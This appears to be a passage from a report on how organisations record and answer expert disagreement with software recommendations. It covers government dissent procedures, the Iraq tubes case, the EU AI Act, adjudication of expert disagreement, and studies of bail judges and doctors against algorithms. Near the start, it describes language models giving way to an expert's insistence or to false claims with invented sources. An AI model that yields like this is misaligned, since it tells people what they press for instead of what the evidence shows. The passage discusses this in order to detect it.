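| **Effect on the answer, with the reason** | No recall: the chance falls to about 2%, because scars often cause such marks |
| **Still in dispute** | Whether the scar explains the whole of the marked region |

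The model's original answer has to stay visible after an expert challenges it. Otherwise, if the model changes its answer to match the expert's, there is no record that the two differed. The software should save the original answer rather than ask the model to repeat it, because the model may restate it inaccurately.

Naming the new evidence distinguishes facts from claims of authority. If the radiologist had written only that she had 20 years' experience and was sure the mark was harmless, the entry for new evidence would be "none" and the model's answer should stay the same. Her experience may be an excellent reason to follow her judgement, but that is for the hospital to decide. The reply should also state whether anyone has checked the source, because models were more likely to accept a false claim included with the question if it cited invented sources.

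Requiring a reason for any change makes it easier to notice when a model changes its recommendation under pressure. It also gives the doctor something to check when the model keeps its recommendation. A short list of the remaining disagreements leaves less room for extra arguments and lets the doctor keep her view without having to win the debate.

The reason a model gives may still be a rationalisation. A hospital can test it by starting a new conversation that contains the original case and the biopsy report, but not the radiologist's opinion or the earlier exchange. If the new answer is also "no recall", the biopsy report was probably enough to change the recommendation. If the new answer is "recall", the change probably had more to do with the radiologist's insistence. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so the test is worth repeating a few times. None of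 these studies tried this form of reply, and a hospital should check that it doesn't take doctors so long that they stop objecting.

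## Formal dissent procedures and what a dissent record contains

A fixed form of reply helps only if someone is required to reply. Some public bodies required replies to dissent long before their staff worked with AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA and the State Department all have formal dissent procedures, which differ in who may file, who must answer and by when, what protects the dissenter, and what happens to the text. These procedures deal with disputes between people, but a hospital that wants its doctors to challenge software has to decide the same four things.

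### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. It has one procedure for objections to a draft and another for objections to a position it has already adopted.

The first is the non-concurrence process, which the NRC (2020) opens to employees who wrote, contributed to, reviewed or have to approve the draft. An employee must normally discuss her objection informally first. If that doesn't resolve it, she fills in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and her proposed alternative. She can ask for a written evaluation, which must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. A senior manager, usually one level above the person who will sign the document, approves the answer.

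The form then goes to everyone who has to approve the draft, and those who have already approved it can change their minds. Except in rare cases, nobody may sign the document until the evaluation is complete, so the objection reaches the employee's colleagues while they can still act on it.

The NRC keeps the form as an official record, even if the employee drops her objection or comes to agree with the document. When a document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes with it. For example, NRC staff enclosed a colleague's non-concurrence and the decision maker's answer with a paper about nuclear reactor inspections, but did not make the enclosure public.

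An employee can also avoid the procedure by asking to come off the list of people who approve the draft. Her supervisor must tell the other approvers about her view, but the official copy will no longer mention her, so people who read it later won't know that she disagreed.

The second procedure is for "differing professional opinions", which the NRC (2023) accepts from contractors as well as employees. The agency normally appoints a panel of three, including someone from the dissenter's list of candidates if she supplies one. Her supervisor can't chair it. The panel reports to a senior manager, who can reject its findings but must give the dissenter a decision and reasons. Only employees can appeal the decision.

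The panel is not supposed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives, so it has to address the argument regardless of who made it. Asking a language model to name the new evidence in its reply has the same advantage.

The NRC forbids reprisals and tells managers not to count a dissent against anyone in a performance appraisal. It doesn't accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can submit one for an employee and relay messages. Even then, the agency can't guarantee secrecy, because its records are subject to freedom of information requests. The NRC revised both procedures partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and their chilling effect on staff.

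In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aimed to answer a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months. That allowed 10 days for screening, 10 for trying to settle the matter informally, 10 for appointing a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. The goal is now 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). For non-concurrences, which used to take 59 days, the goal is 11 to 15. Staff now work on a dissent full-time until they finish, and the agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue.

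A new screening tool ranks dissents by their safety significance, and those ranked higher get more resources. Congress had told the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that dissents should affect its schedules only in proportion to that significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) made a similar recommendation.

A fast answer is more useful to a dissenter, particularly if the decision is still open. But the NRC now aims to complete the whole procedure in less time than the manager used to have just to consider the panel's report. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would be as thorough as before. The evidence so far is two trial cases, both non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. The screening tool also requires someone to judge how serious an objection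 is before anyone has examined it, which is awkward when the objection is that colleagues have underestimated a danger.

King also said that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Like a low override rate, this figure is hard to interpret, because informal discussions may settle nearly all disagreements or staff may be keeping their objections to themselves.

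### NASA and the State Department

NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. During the flight, managers had failed to pursue engineers' requests for images of a wing that foam had struck. Under NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent.

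If someone at NASA files a formal dissent, and there is time, she and her opponents write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of NASA. The decision becomes part of the project's record. NASA sets no fixed deadline but expects managers to resolve disputes quickly.

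A joint document would suit disputes about software, because it separates the facts both sides have from those that only one side has. Someone responsible for the software would have to write its half. NASA's second option, to disagree but support the decision, is riskier, because it results in silent compliance unless somebody writes down the disagreement.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to send objections to foreign policy directly to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. Under long-standing rules in the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, the staff acknowledge a message within two working days and normally reply in full within 30 to 60. The department can discipline anyone who retaliates against the author or discloses the message without permission.

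Few people ever see these messages. This secrecy encourages staff to write them, but it also keeps most of their colleagues from learning from them. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did the next month. When a congressional committee demanded the text in 2023, the department at first refused, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. It eventually let members read a copy without the signatories' names.

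| Procedure | Who may file | Who answers, and by when | Protection | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC non-concurrence** | Employees involved in a draft | A senior manager, in 11 to 15 business days | Ban on reprisals; no blame for delays | Stays on file with the document |
| **NRC differing professional opinion** | Most employees, and contractors | A senior manager, in 11 to 21 business days | Ban on reprisals; confidential filing through a manager | Stays on file; management decides on publication |
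| **NASA formal dissent** | Team members | The next level of management, with no fixed deadline | Ban on retribution; right of appeal | Joins the project's record |
| **State Department Dissent Channel** | American employees | Policy planning staff, normally in 30 to 60 working days | Ban on reprisals; restricted circulation | Goes to a few senior officials |

The NRC deadlines are its 2026 targets. Even those are far too slow for a mammogram, and no hospital could appoint a panel each time a radiologist disagrees with the software's mark. A hospital could still keep the principle that a named person must answer within a set time, and reserve panels for objections that recur.

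### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. One of its main questions was why Iraq had been trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, and regarded the attempted purchases as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

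Two agencies disagreed. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, concluded that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy experts' judgement that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought Iraq far more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. The estimate included both objections, the names of the agencies and the State Department's reasons.

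The dissenters were right. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq's efforts to make 81 mm rockets best explained its purchases. It also found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

But the dissent did not change the decision. Congress authorised the use of force less than two weeks after the agencies finished the estimate. A public version, released in the meantime, mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name the agencies that held this view. Readers couldn't tell that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

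The phrase "most agencies" also implies that every agency's opinion counts equally, as in a vote. On a technical question about centrifuges, the reader needed to know who had relevant expertise and what their reasons were. The Energy Department's position was also easy to discount, because the department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and objected only to the evidence from the tubes.

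The dissent later let investigators see who had doubted the evidence and why. One such case doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. The State Department's bureau recorded no objection to the estimate's conclusion, also wrong, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### A dissent record, field by field

A dissent record for everyday use should be short, and software should fill in as much of it as possible, because a caseworker has a few minutes rather than the weeks it takes to write an intelligence estimate.

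Suppose a county uses software to score calls about children who may be at risk, and a caseworker needs her supervisor's approval to investigate a call with a low score. The county asks caseworkers for a first judgement before it shows them the score. The table lists the purpose of each field in the dissent record, with an example entry for an invented call.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
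| **Case and system version** | Lets others find the file and the exact software | Call 2214; risk tool 3.2 |
| **Recommendation as shown** | Preserves what the caseworker saw, in case the software later gives a different answer | Score 5 of 20, no investigation; 3 March, 10:05 |
| **First judgement and its time** | Shows what she thought before the software could influence her | Investigate; 3 March, 9:50 |
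| **Final judgement** | Shows whether she changed her mind after seeing the score | Investigate; 3 March, 10:20 |
| **Ground of challenge** | Sends the objection to someone who can deal with it | A relevant fact is missing |
| **Missing fact and its source** | Gives a colleague something to check | The mother's violent former partner has moved back in, according to the school nurse, who heard it from an aunt |
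| **Confidence** | Shows how sure she is, and lets her compare this with the results later | 70% sure that he lives there |
| **What would change her mind** | Tells the person who replies what to look for | Evidence that he lives elsewhere |
| **Who replied and how** | Shows whether anyone dealt with the objection | Supervisor, 11:40: his probation officer visited him yesterday at his home in another city. No investigation. The caseworker now agrees |
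| **Outcome when known** | Helps the county learn who was right | 3 September: no further calls about the family |

The caseworker was probably wrong about the former partner, but she was right to raise the concern. Because she had said what would change her mind, the supervisor could settle the question with one phone call instead of arguing over whether a score of 5 was too low. The source of the information also matters, because the nurse was only repeating what an aunt had told her.

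The outcome entry is weak evidence, because nobody visited the family and the absence of further calls doesn't prove that the child was safe. The record should state what happened, as it does here, rather than a conclusion such as "software correct".

The caseworker can choose the ground of challenge from the five already described, which range from a wrong input to a wrong goal. The software can enter the case, version, recommendation and times automatically, so she only has to make a few quick choices and write two sentences, one about the missing fact and one about what would change her mind.

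### Whether a later reader can use the record

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for records of decisions that were open to dispute. A reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to do four things:

1. **Explain** why the decision maker reached the decision.
2. **Bound** the decision, meaning work out what others may and may not rely on it for.
3. **Re-derive** the decision from the same material and rules, or see why that isn't possible.
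4. **Challenge** the decision, which requires knowing what to dispute and where to take the objection.

The record must also describe the decision accurately, even if the decision was wrong, because an accurate record helps a reviewer find the mistake.

The caseworker's record does fairly well on the first test, because a reader can see that the probation officer's visit settled the matter. To re-derive the decision, the reader would also need the county's rule for investigating calls with low scores, so the record should cite it. The record does worse on the other two tests. "No investigation" could mislead a future caseworker into thinking the county had found the home safe, when the supervisor had only established where one man lived. The record also doesn't include where the caseworker could have appealed.

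Two more lines would fix this. One could say, "This decision doesn't establish that the child is safe, and it should be reviewed if the former partner returns." The other could name the person who hears appeals.

Brandes also tested how far software can check such records. He wrote a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must contain, and three invented records. He then made 164 versions of the records, each with one defect. The schema check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required top-level field, but none of the 113 with other defects, such as an empty answer. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all blank.

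Better checks can catch blank fields and impossible dates, but they miss empty phrases such as "route to the responsible reviewer", and a false record can pass all of them. If the caseworker had invented the call from the school nurse, her record would look the same. Someone could discover this only by asking the nurse or looking at a record the caseworker didn't control.

The software, not the caseworker, should record the time of the caseworker's first judgement. Otherwise she could look at the score, agree with it, and enter the same answer as her "first" judgement. Brandes suggests flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, because a reader can't tell a late explanation from a rationalisation.

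*Record Sufficiency* is a preprint by a single author, who wrote the schema, the invented records and the checks, and chose the defects. The result therefore shows what such a check can miss, but not how often real records are faulty. No organisation has tested whether the four tests improve decisions.

EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading the number was 24. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the results, but there was no independent human coder. Still, the sample suggests that a legal duty to give reasons doesn't by itself produce informative ones.

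### When to ask for reasons

The UK Home Office asks for a reason when a caseworker rejects one of IPIC's recommendations but not when she accepts one. An organisation could ask for reasons in both cases, which would be fairer but take much more time. If it records experts' first judgements, it would do better to ask for a reason only when the first judgement conflicts with the recommendation, whichever of the two the expert finally chooses.

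Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the software on 15 of 100 scans and defers to it on 9 of those 15, and each reason takes two minutes to write.

| When the radiologist has to give a reason | Reasons | Time | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only when she rejects a recommendation** | 6 | 12 minutes | Why she overrode the software |
| **Always** | 100 | 200 minutes | Everything, if she still takes care by the hundredth scan |
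| **When her first judgement conflicts with the recommendation** | 15 | 30 minutes | Why she overrode the software, and why she gave way |

The last option also removes the incentive to agree, since a radiologist who changes her answer to match the software's still has to give a reason. But it creates a new incentive to guess the software's answer in advance and enter that as the first judgement. A hospital could look for this by checking whether first judgements gradually become more like the recommendations, although that could also mean radiologists are learning from the software.

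### Fixed codes or free text

Reason codes are quick to enter and easy to count. If 40 caseworkers select "a relevant fact is missing" in a month, the agency knows it may have a problem with its data. But the code doesn't identify which fact is missing, and people easily fall back on a vague standard reason, as doctors have done when overriding drug warnings.

Free text can record details such as a biopsy report or a call from a nurse, but someone has to read it, and people can still be vague. Brandes classed a statement as generic if it would be equally true of any similar decision. Anyone filling in a dissent record can apply the same test.

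It seems best for a dissent record to include both a code giving the reason for the challenge and one sentence stating the specific fact. The form should require the sentence even from someone who selects "other".

### Named or confidential records

Nobody can ask an anonymous objector what she knows, as with the juniors' messages that a language model rephrased. But a junior doctor may not want her department head to see how often she disagrees with software he chose.

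As a compromise, the NRC uses a go-between, which lets the panel question a dissenter without learning who she is. This would be slow for daily work. A hospital could instead show the dissenter's name only to the people who treat the patient or answer the objection, and remove it before anyone analyses the records. Colleagues may still recognise the author, as they may on a small panel.

The NRC also asks dissenters to use job titles instead of other people's names when giving their reasons, partly to avoid a chilling effect. This is sensible for disputes about software too, where a dissenter can write "The scan software and the second reader both missed the biopsy report" without accusing a colleague by name.

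### Every case or a sample

An organisation can use a random sample of cases to estimate how often experts disagree with the software, but it has to let experts object in every case to catch individual mistakes.

Suppose a county handles 10,000 calls a year, and in 20 of them a caseworker knows a crucial fact that the software lacks. If the county collects dissent records for a random 5% of calls, it can expect to catch only one of those 20. But if it relies only on caseworkers who volunteer their dissents, it won't know how many others disagreed but stayed silent.

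The county can do both by making a short form available for every call and requiring a first judgement and a full record for a random sample of calls. Comparing how often disagreement appears in each shows roughly how many dissents go unrecorded, provided that both forms ask about disagreement in the same way.

### The risk of defensive records

People write records differently when they expect an inspector or a lawyer to read them. Brandes cites a survey in which Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 practitioners about record-keeping meant to hold organisations accountable. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation described it as positive. But some described colleagues who altered the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified records.

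A doctor who worries about liability may leave her doubts out of a dissent record, or she may object to most recommendations so that her objection is on file if something goes wrong. If she files 60 objections for every 100 recommendations, reviewers are unlikely to have time to answer them all, and the few that matter will be hard to find.

The fields for a doctor's confidence and for what would change her mind make it a little harder to object routinely. She has to say how sure she is each time, and the hospital can compare her answers with the outcomes. But if managers use that comparison to rank or discipline staff, doctors will start to record whatever protects their scores. It is safer to show each doctor her own results and show managers only totals, with exceptions for serious misconduct that the hospital explains in advance.

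A hospital can also ask clinicians to record what they observed instead of judging the recommendation. "I can't see a scar in this image" is easier to write honestly than "The recommendation was negligent."

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, policing, migration control and decisions about public benefits. Three of its articles come closest to addressing dissent.

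Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

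Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

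Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

The Act protects the power to override a recommendation, but these articles don't specify how to record a disagreement. An organisation doesn't have to note the expert's first judgement, her reasons for following or rejecting the advice, or any reply to her objection. A log could include the software's score of 5 for call 2214 at 10:05 but omit the caseworker's warning. Even where two people must confirm a match, the Act doesn't require a record of why one of them refused.

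Six months may also be too short to learn who was right. The plan for the German breast screening study included two to three years of follow-up to find out which rejected alerts had been correct. An organisation that deletes its logs after the minimum period may learn the outcome but no longer know what the software recommended. Organisations should therefore keep the recommendation in the dissent record itself and base the retention period on how long outcomes take to appear, within the limits of data protection law.

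Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the explanation must cover the system's role. The article doesn't require organisations to record the expert's judgement before she sees the system's recommendation, but such a record would help them explain that role accurately, because it would show whether she had already reached the same conclusion.

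An EU amending law has postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

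## Settling disagreements and learning from them

Settling a disagreement and learning from it are separate tasks. When a caseworker disputes a risk score, her supervisor has to decide that day whether to investigate, and can do so without anyone ever learning who was right. A year later, the county may have several hundred dissent records, and it can ask which caseworkers tend to be right, where the software fails and which calls are hard for everybody. It can learn from these disputes only if it knows how they turned out, and that knowledge comes too late for the families involved.

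### Adjudication step by step

A tiebreaker settles a dispute quickly but doesn't show why the first two judges disagreed. Structured adjudication asks the experts themselves to reconsider and give reasons. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tried it with 36 experts, most of them certified sleep technologists, who had to say which stage of sleep a patient was in during each 30-second window of an overnight recording. Groups of three worked on one recording each:

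1. Each expert classifies every window alone.
2. The software lists the windows on which the three differ.
3. One expert at a time goes through the list. She sees her colleagues' current answers and reasons under pseudonyms.
4. She answers again, cites at least one rule from the classification guidelines, and indicates how far the recording meets its conditions. She can also add a comment.
5. Once each expert has had a turn, a window counts as resolved if all three agree on it.

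The pseudonyms were a response to earlier trials in which three experts met in person and by video, and the most dominant person, or the one who seemed most expert, sometimes swayed the others.

The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). Adjudication resolved 2,876 of those and left 1,667 (37%) in dispute. In the earlier face-to-face trial, some disagreements were resolved when someone changed the display settings, because the experts had been seeing the data displayed differently. Others involved harder questions, such as exactly where one feature of the signal ended and the next began. Schaekermann and colleagues found that the experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines contributed to the initial disagreements and affected whether discussion resolved them.

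The answer for a resolved window may still be wrong, because the only test was whether the three experts agreed. The screen showed how many votes each answer had, so an expert could see that she was outvoted, though not by whom. Whoever went first also couldn't respond to the reasons the others gave later. There is some evidence that discussion makes answers more accurate, for example in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), but that study used crowd workers who classified text.

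Somebody still has to decide the cases that remain in dispute. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist reviewed the records whenever two annotators gave different answers. The study also separated disagreements that would change a patient's treatment from those that wouldn't. A hospital with little time could start with the ones that would. The drawback is that everybody else was then scored against the haematologist's answer, which treated one person's opinion as the truth.

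*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives examples of a fact checker and a medical expert adjudicating possible errors in medical text. In one, the expert changes her judgement after reading the comments. In another, the two still disagree at the end. In a third, both find an error, but the expert adds a qualification that the final yes-or-no label can't record. The adjudicators don't know how a case reached them, and a hospital could similarly hide which of two answers came from the software.

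The specialists' discussion is worth keeping after the case is closed. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists. Those who read the specialists' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only which of their own answers were wrong.

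### How to score overrides

In an invented example, an agency reviews 80 expert overrides of a software system's recommendations and knows the outcome of every one. In each case, the expert said either that the software lacked a relevant fact or that it had the facts but weighed them badly. Because every recommendation was a yes or a no, the software was right whenever the override was wrong.

| Ground | Overrides | Expert right | Share right | 95% interval | Correct decisions gained or lost |
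|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing context** | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% | +10 |
| **Different weighing** | 60 | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% | −18 |
| **All** | 80 | 36 | 45% | 35% to 56% | −8 |

The 45% alone is not enough reason for the agency to restrict overrides. Following the software would have produced 44 correct decisions instead of 36, but the interval includes 50%, so the overrides could equally well be harmless. A general restriction would also have blocked the overrides in the 15 cases where an expert knew something that the software didn't.

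A 75% share of correct overrides would justify leaving experts free to override the software when they can name a missing fact. The agency would also have reason to look at which facts they named. If ten of the 20 overrides concerned the same fact, the agency should try to give it to the software. The exact figure is uncertain, since three fewer correct overrides would have lowered it to 60%.

The 35% figure is a reason to have a second person check overrides that rest on weighing. The whole interval lies below 50%, so these overrides probably reduce the number of correct decisions. At 35%, they might still do more good than harm if the mistakes they prevent are more than about 1.9 times as bad as the mistakes they introduce (65 divided by 35).

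None of these figures would justify ranking the experts. If 16 people made the 80 overrides, each made five on average, and the difference between getting two right and getting four right could easily be luck. Experts should also record their reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, they may later attribute their correct overrides to context the system lacked and their incorrect ones to a difference of opinion.

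The agency should also score the disagreements in which an expert gave up her first judgement, since a list of overrides leaves them out.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Agencies rarely know the outcome of every case. A judge who releases a defendant before trial will learn whether he comes back to court, but if she detains him, nobody will know what he would have done. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses this example to explain the selective-labels problem, which arises when a decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. Medicine has long had its own version, called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when a test's accuracy can be measured only on the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test.

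Missing outcomes can make a score of how often an expert's overrides are right almost meaningless. Suppose a judge overrides 80 recommendations. She releases 30 people the software would have detained, and 24 of them do not offend. She detains the other 50, whom the software would have released. She was right at least 24 times, but nobody can know how many of the 50 would have offended if released, so her true score could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

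Guessing the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released may not work either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the judge may have acted on information that isn't in the record. If she detained a man because he had threatened a witness, a released man with the same age and criminal history is a poor guide to what the detained man would have done. There may also be no similar defendant who was released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that if people always decide a certain kind of case the same way, its outcome may never enter the data.

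### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem for 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues measured success by how many of the released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended, which they call misconduct.

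A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

That requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so they saw similar defendants, and lenient judges released the kinds of people whom strict judges detained. As a simplified example, suppose judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct among 13% of them, and judges who release 90% see it among 14%. Extending a straight line through those points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% if everyone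 were released. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for the defendants below each of several score cutoffs.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people to release at random, though this figure is uncertain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Without the random assignment, the data would have shown almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers instead assumed the best and the worst about every detained defendant, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

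The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The estimated misconduct rate if every defendant had been released was 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, lower than the rate among those they released. The calculation is fragile, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would shift the 9% by about six points.

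The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm didn't override it noticeably more or less often than the rest, so an override rate wouldn't have identified them. Their use of facts that the algorithm lacked seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated person arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

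Skill persisted over time, as judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second. But Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify each one's performance reliably, even with an average of hundreds of cases per judge. An agency with five overrides per expert could not measure each expert's skill reliably.

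The 90% figure cannot be assumed to hold for experts in general. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers, so they had little of the direct contact that gives a doctor or caseworker context the algorithm lacks. The comparison also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law told them to. Angelova and colleagues tested this assumption by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and found that 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

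### Whether experts know something the model doesn't

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something useful. She may know a relevant fact but give it too much weight, or use it well but be careless about everything else. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge that doesn't depend on whether the expert is more accurate than the model.

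The test uses pairs of cases with identical values for all of the model's inputs. For example, two patients arrive at an emergency department with internal bleeding and the same values for all nine inputs to the standard risk score. The doctor admits one and sends the other home. If she has no information beyond those inputs, her choice between the two is no better than a coin toss, and swapping her decisions should reduce errors as often as it increases them. If swapping nearly always increases errors, she must have been using other relevant information.

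Let X be the model's inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgement. The hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, meaning that the expert's judgement doesn't help predict the outcome once the inputs are known. The software makes many copies of the data, randomly swaps the expert's judgements within each pair, and counts how often a shuffled copy has as few errors as the real data. If that almost never happens, the hypothesis is probably false.

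Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients at three hospitals. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased errors in 42 and reduced them in 2. In the remaining 956, it would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had treated them alike. If swaps were equally likely to increase or reduce errors, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p < 0.001).

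Yet the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, while a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 2 was right 66% of the time. Most of the doctors' errors were unnecessary admissions. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed hospital care, compared with 97% for the rule. If the hospital had compared accuracy alone, it might have replaced the doctors and lost what they knew. That knowledge may have included whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but isn't among the nine inputs.

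The test shows that useful information exists, but not what it is or whether experts should be free to override the score. In this case the better response might be to ask every patient about blood thinners and add the answer to the score. The test also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't change the outcome. Here a different specialist usually decided on treatment, and the researchers counted discharged patients who had to come back. Both facts reduce that problem but don't remove it.

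Identical pairs are easy to find with nine simple inputs and impossible to find with X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that a whole set of models can't tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

for some small α. In words, within the group no model's prediction has more than a weak relationship with the outcome. If the expert's judgement does, she is adding something.

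They tried this with eight leading algorithms and 500 chest X-rays. For 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms predicted a partly or fully collapsed lung, so none of them could separate the sick from the healthy in that group. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in the group and caught 84.0% of the sick ones. These percentages imply that 42 of the patients were healthy and 106 were sick, so letting her decide these cases would have raised the number of correct diagnoses by only one, from 106 to 107. Her reading is more useful as additional evidence, because a patient she cleared was more likely to be healthy than one she didn't.

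The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, so they had no extra context to offer and must have read the same image differently. The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the outvoted readers may have been right.

### Keeping every expert's label

That majority vote illustrates a more general loss. When several experts label a case, developers often keep only the most common answer and train the software on it. Here are two scans, each with five readings:

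| Scan | Readings | Majority label | Share of readers who say "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 suspicious, 0 normal | Suspicious | 1.0 |
| **B** | 3 suspicious, 2 normal | Suspicious | 0.6 |

The majority labels are identical, so software trained on them cannot learn that scan B divided the readers. A soft label keeps the shares, which for B are 0.6 suspicious and 0.4 normal. We can score a prediction by its distance from the soft label. If the software gives B 0.9 for suspicious and 0.1 for normal, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is zero. Against the majority label (1 and 0), the confident prediction scores better, with a distance of 0.2 compared with 0.8 for the prediction that reflects the dispute.

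A soft label doesn't record who disagreed. Another approach is to predict each reader's answer separately. Software that predicts "suspicious" for all five readers of scan B is wrong about two of them, an error rate of 40%.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on Learning With Disagreements, a fifteen-team competition that tested both approaches on four collections of text. One collection contained social media replies that 506 people had labelled as ironic or not. On this collection, the best system predicted individual answers with an error rate of 28.9%, and it was the only system to do significantly better than always giving the most common answer, which had an error rate of 31.6%. Systems were better at predicting the spread of answers. The best system's predictions were an average distance of 0.42 from the actual spread, compared with 0.52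 for the simple baseline.

Results were much better on a collection in which the same four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. The best system there had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. The three leading systems all used the explanations, which supports asking experts to explain their reasons in a sentence. But an explanation can reveal the answer it accompanies, and the habits of four people are also easier to learn than those of 506. Information about annotators' age or gender barely improved the overall winner, which relied on examples of each person's earlier answers.

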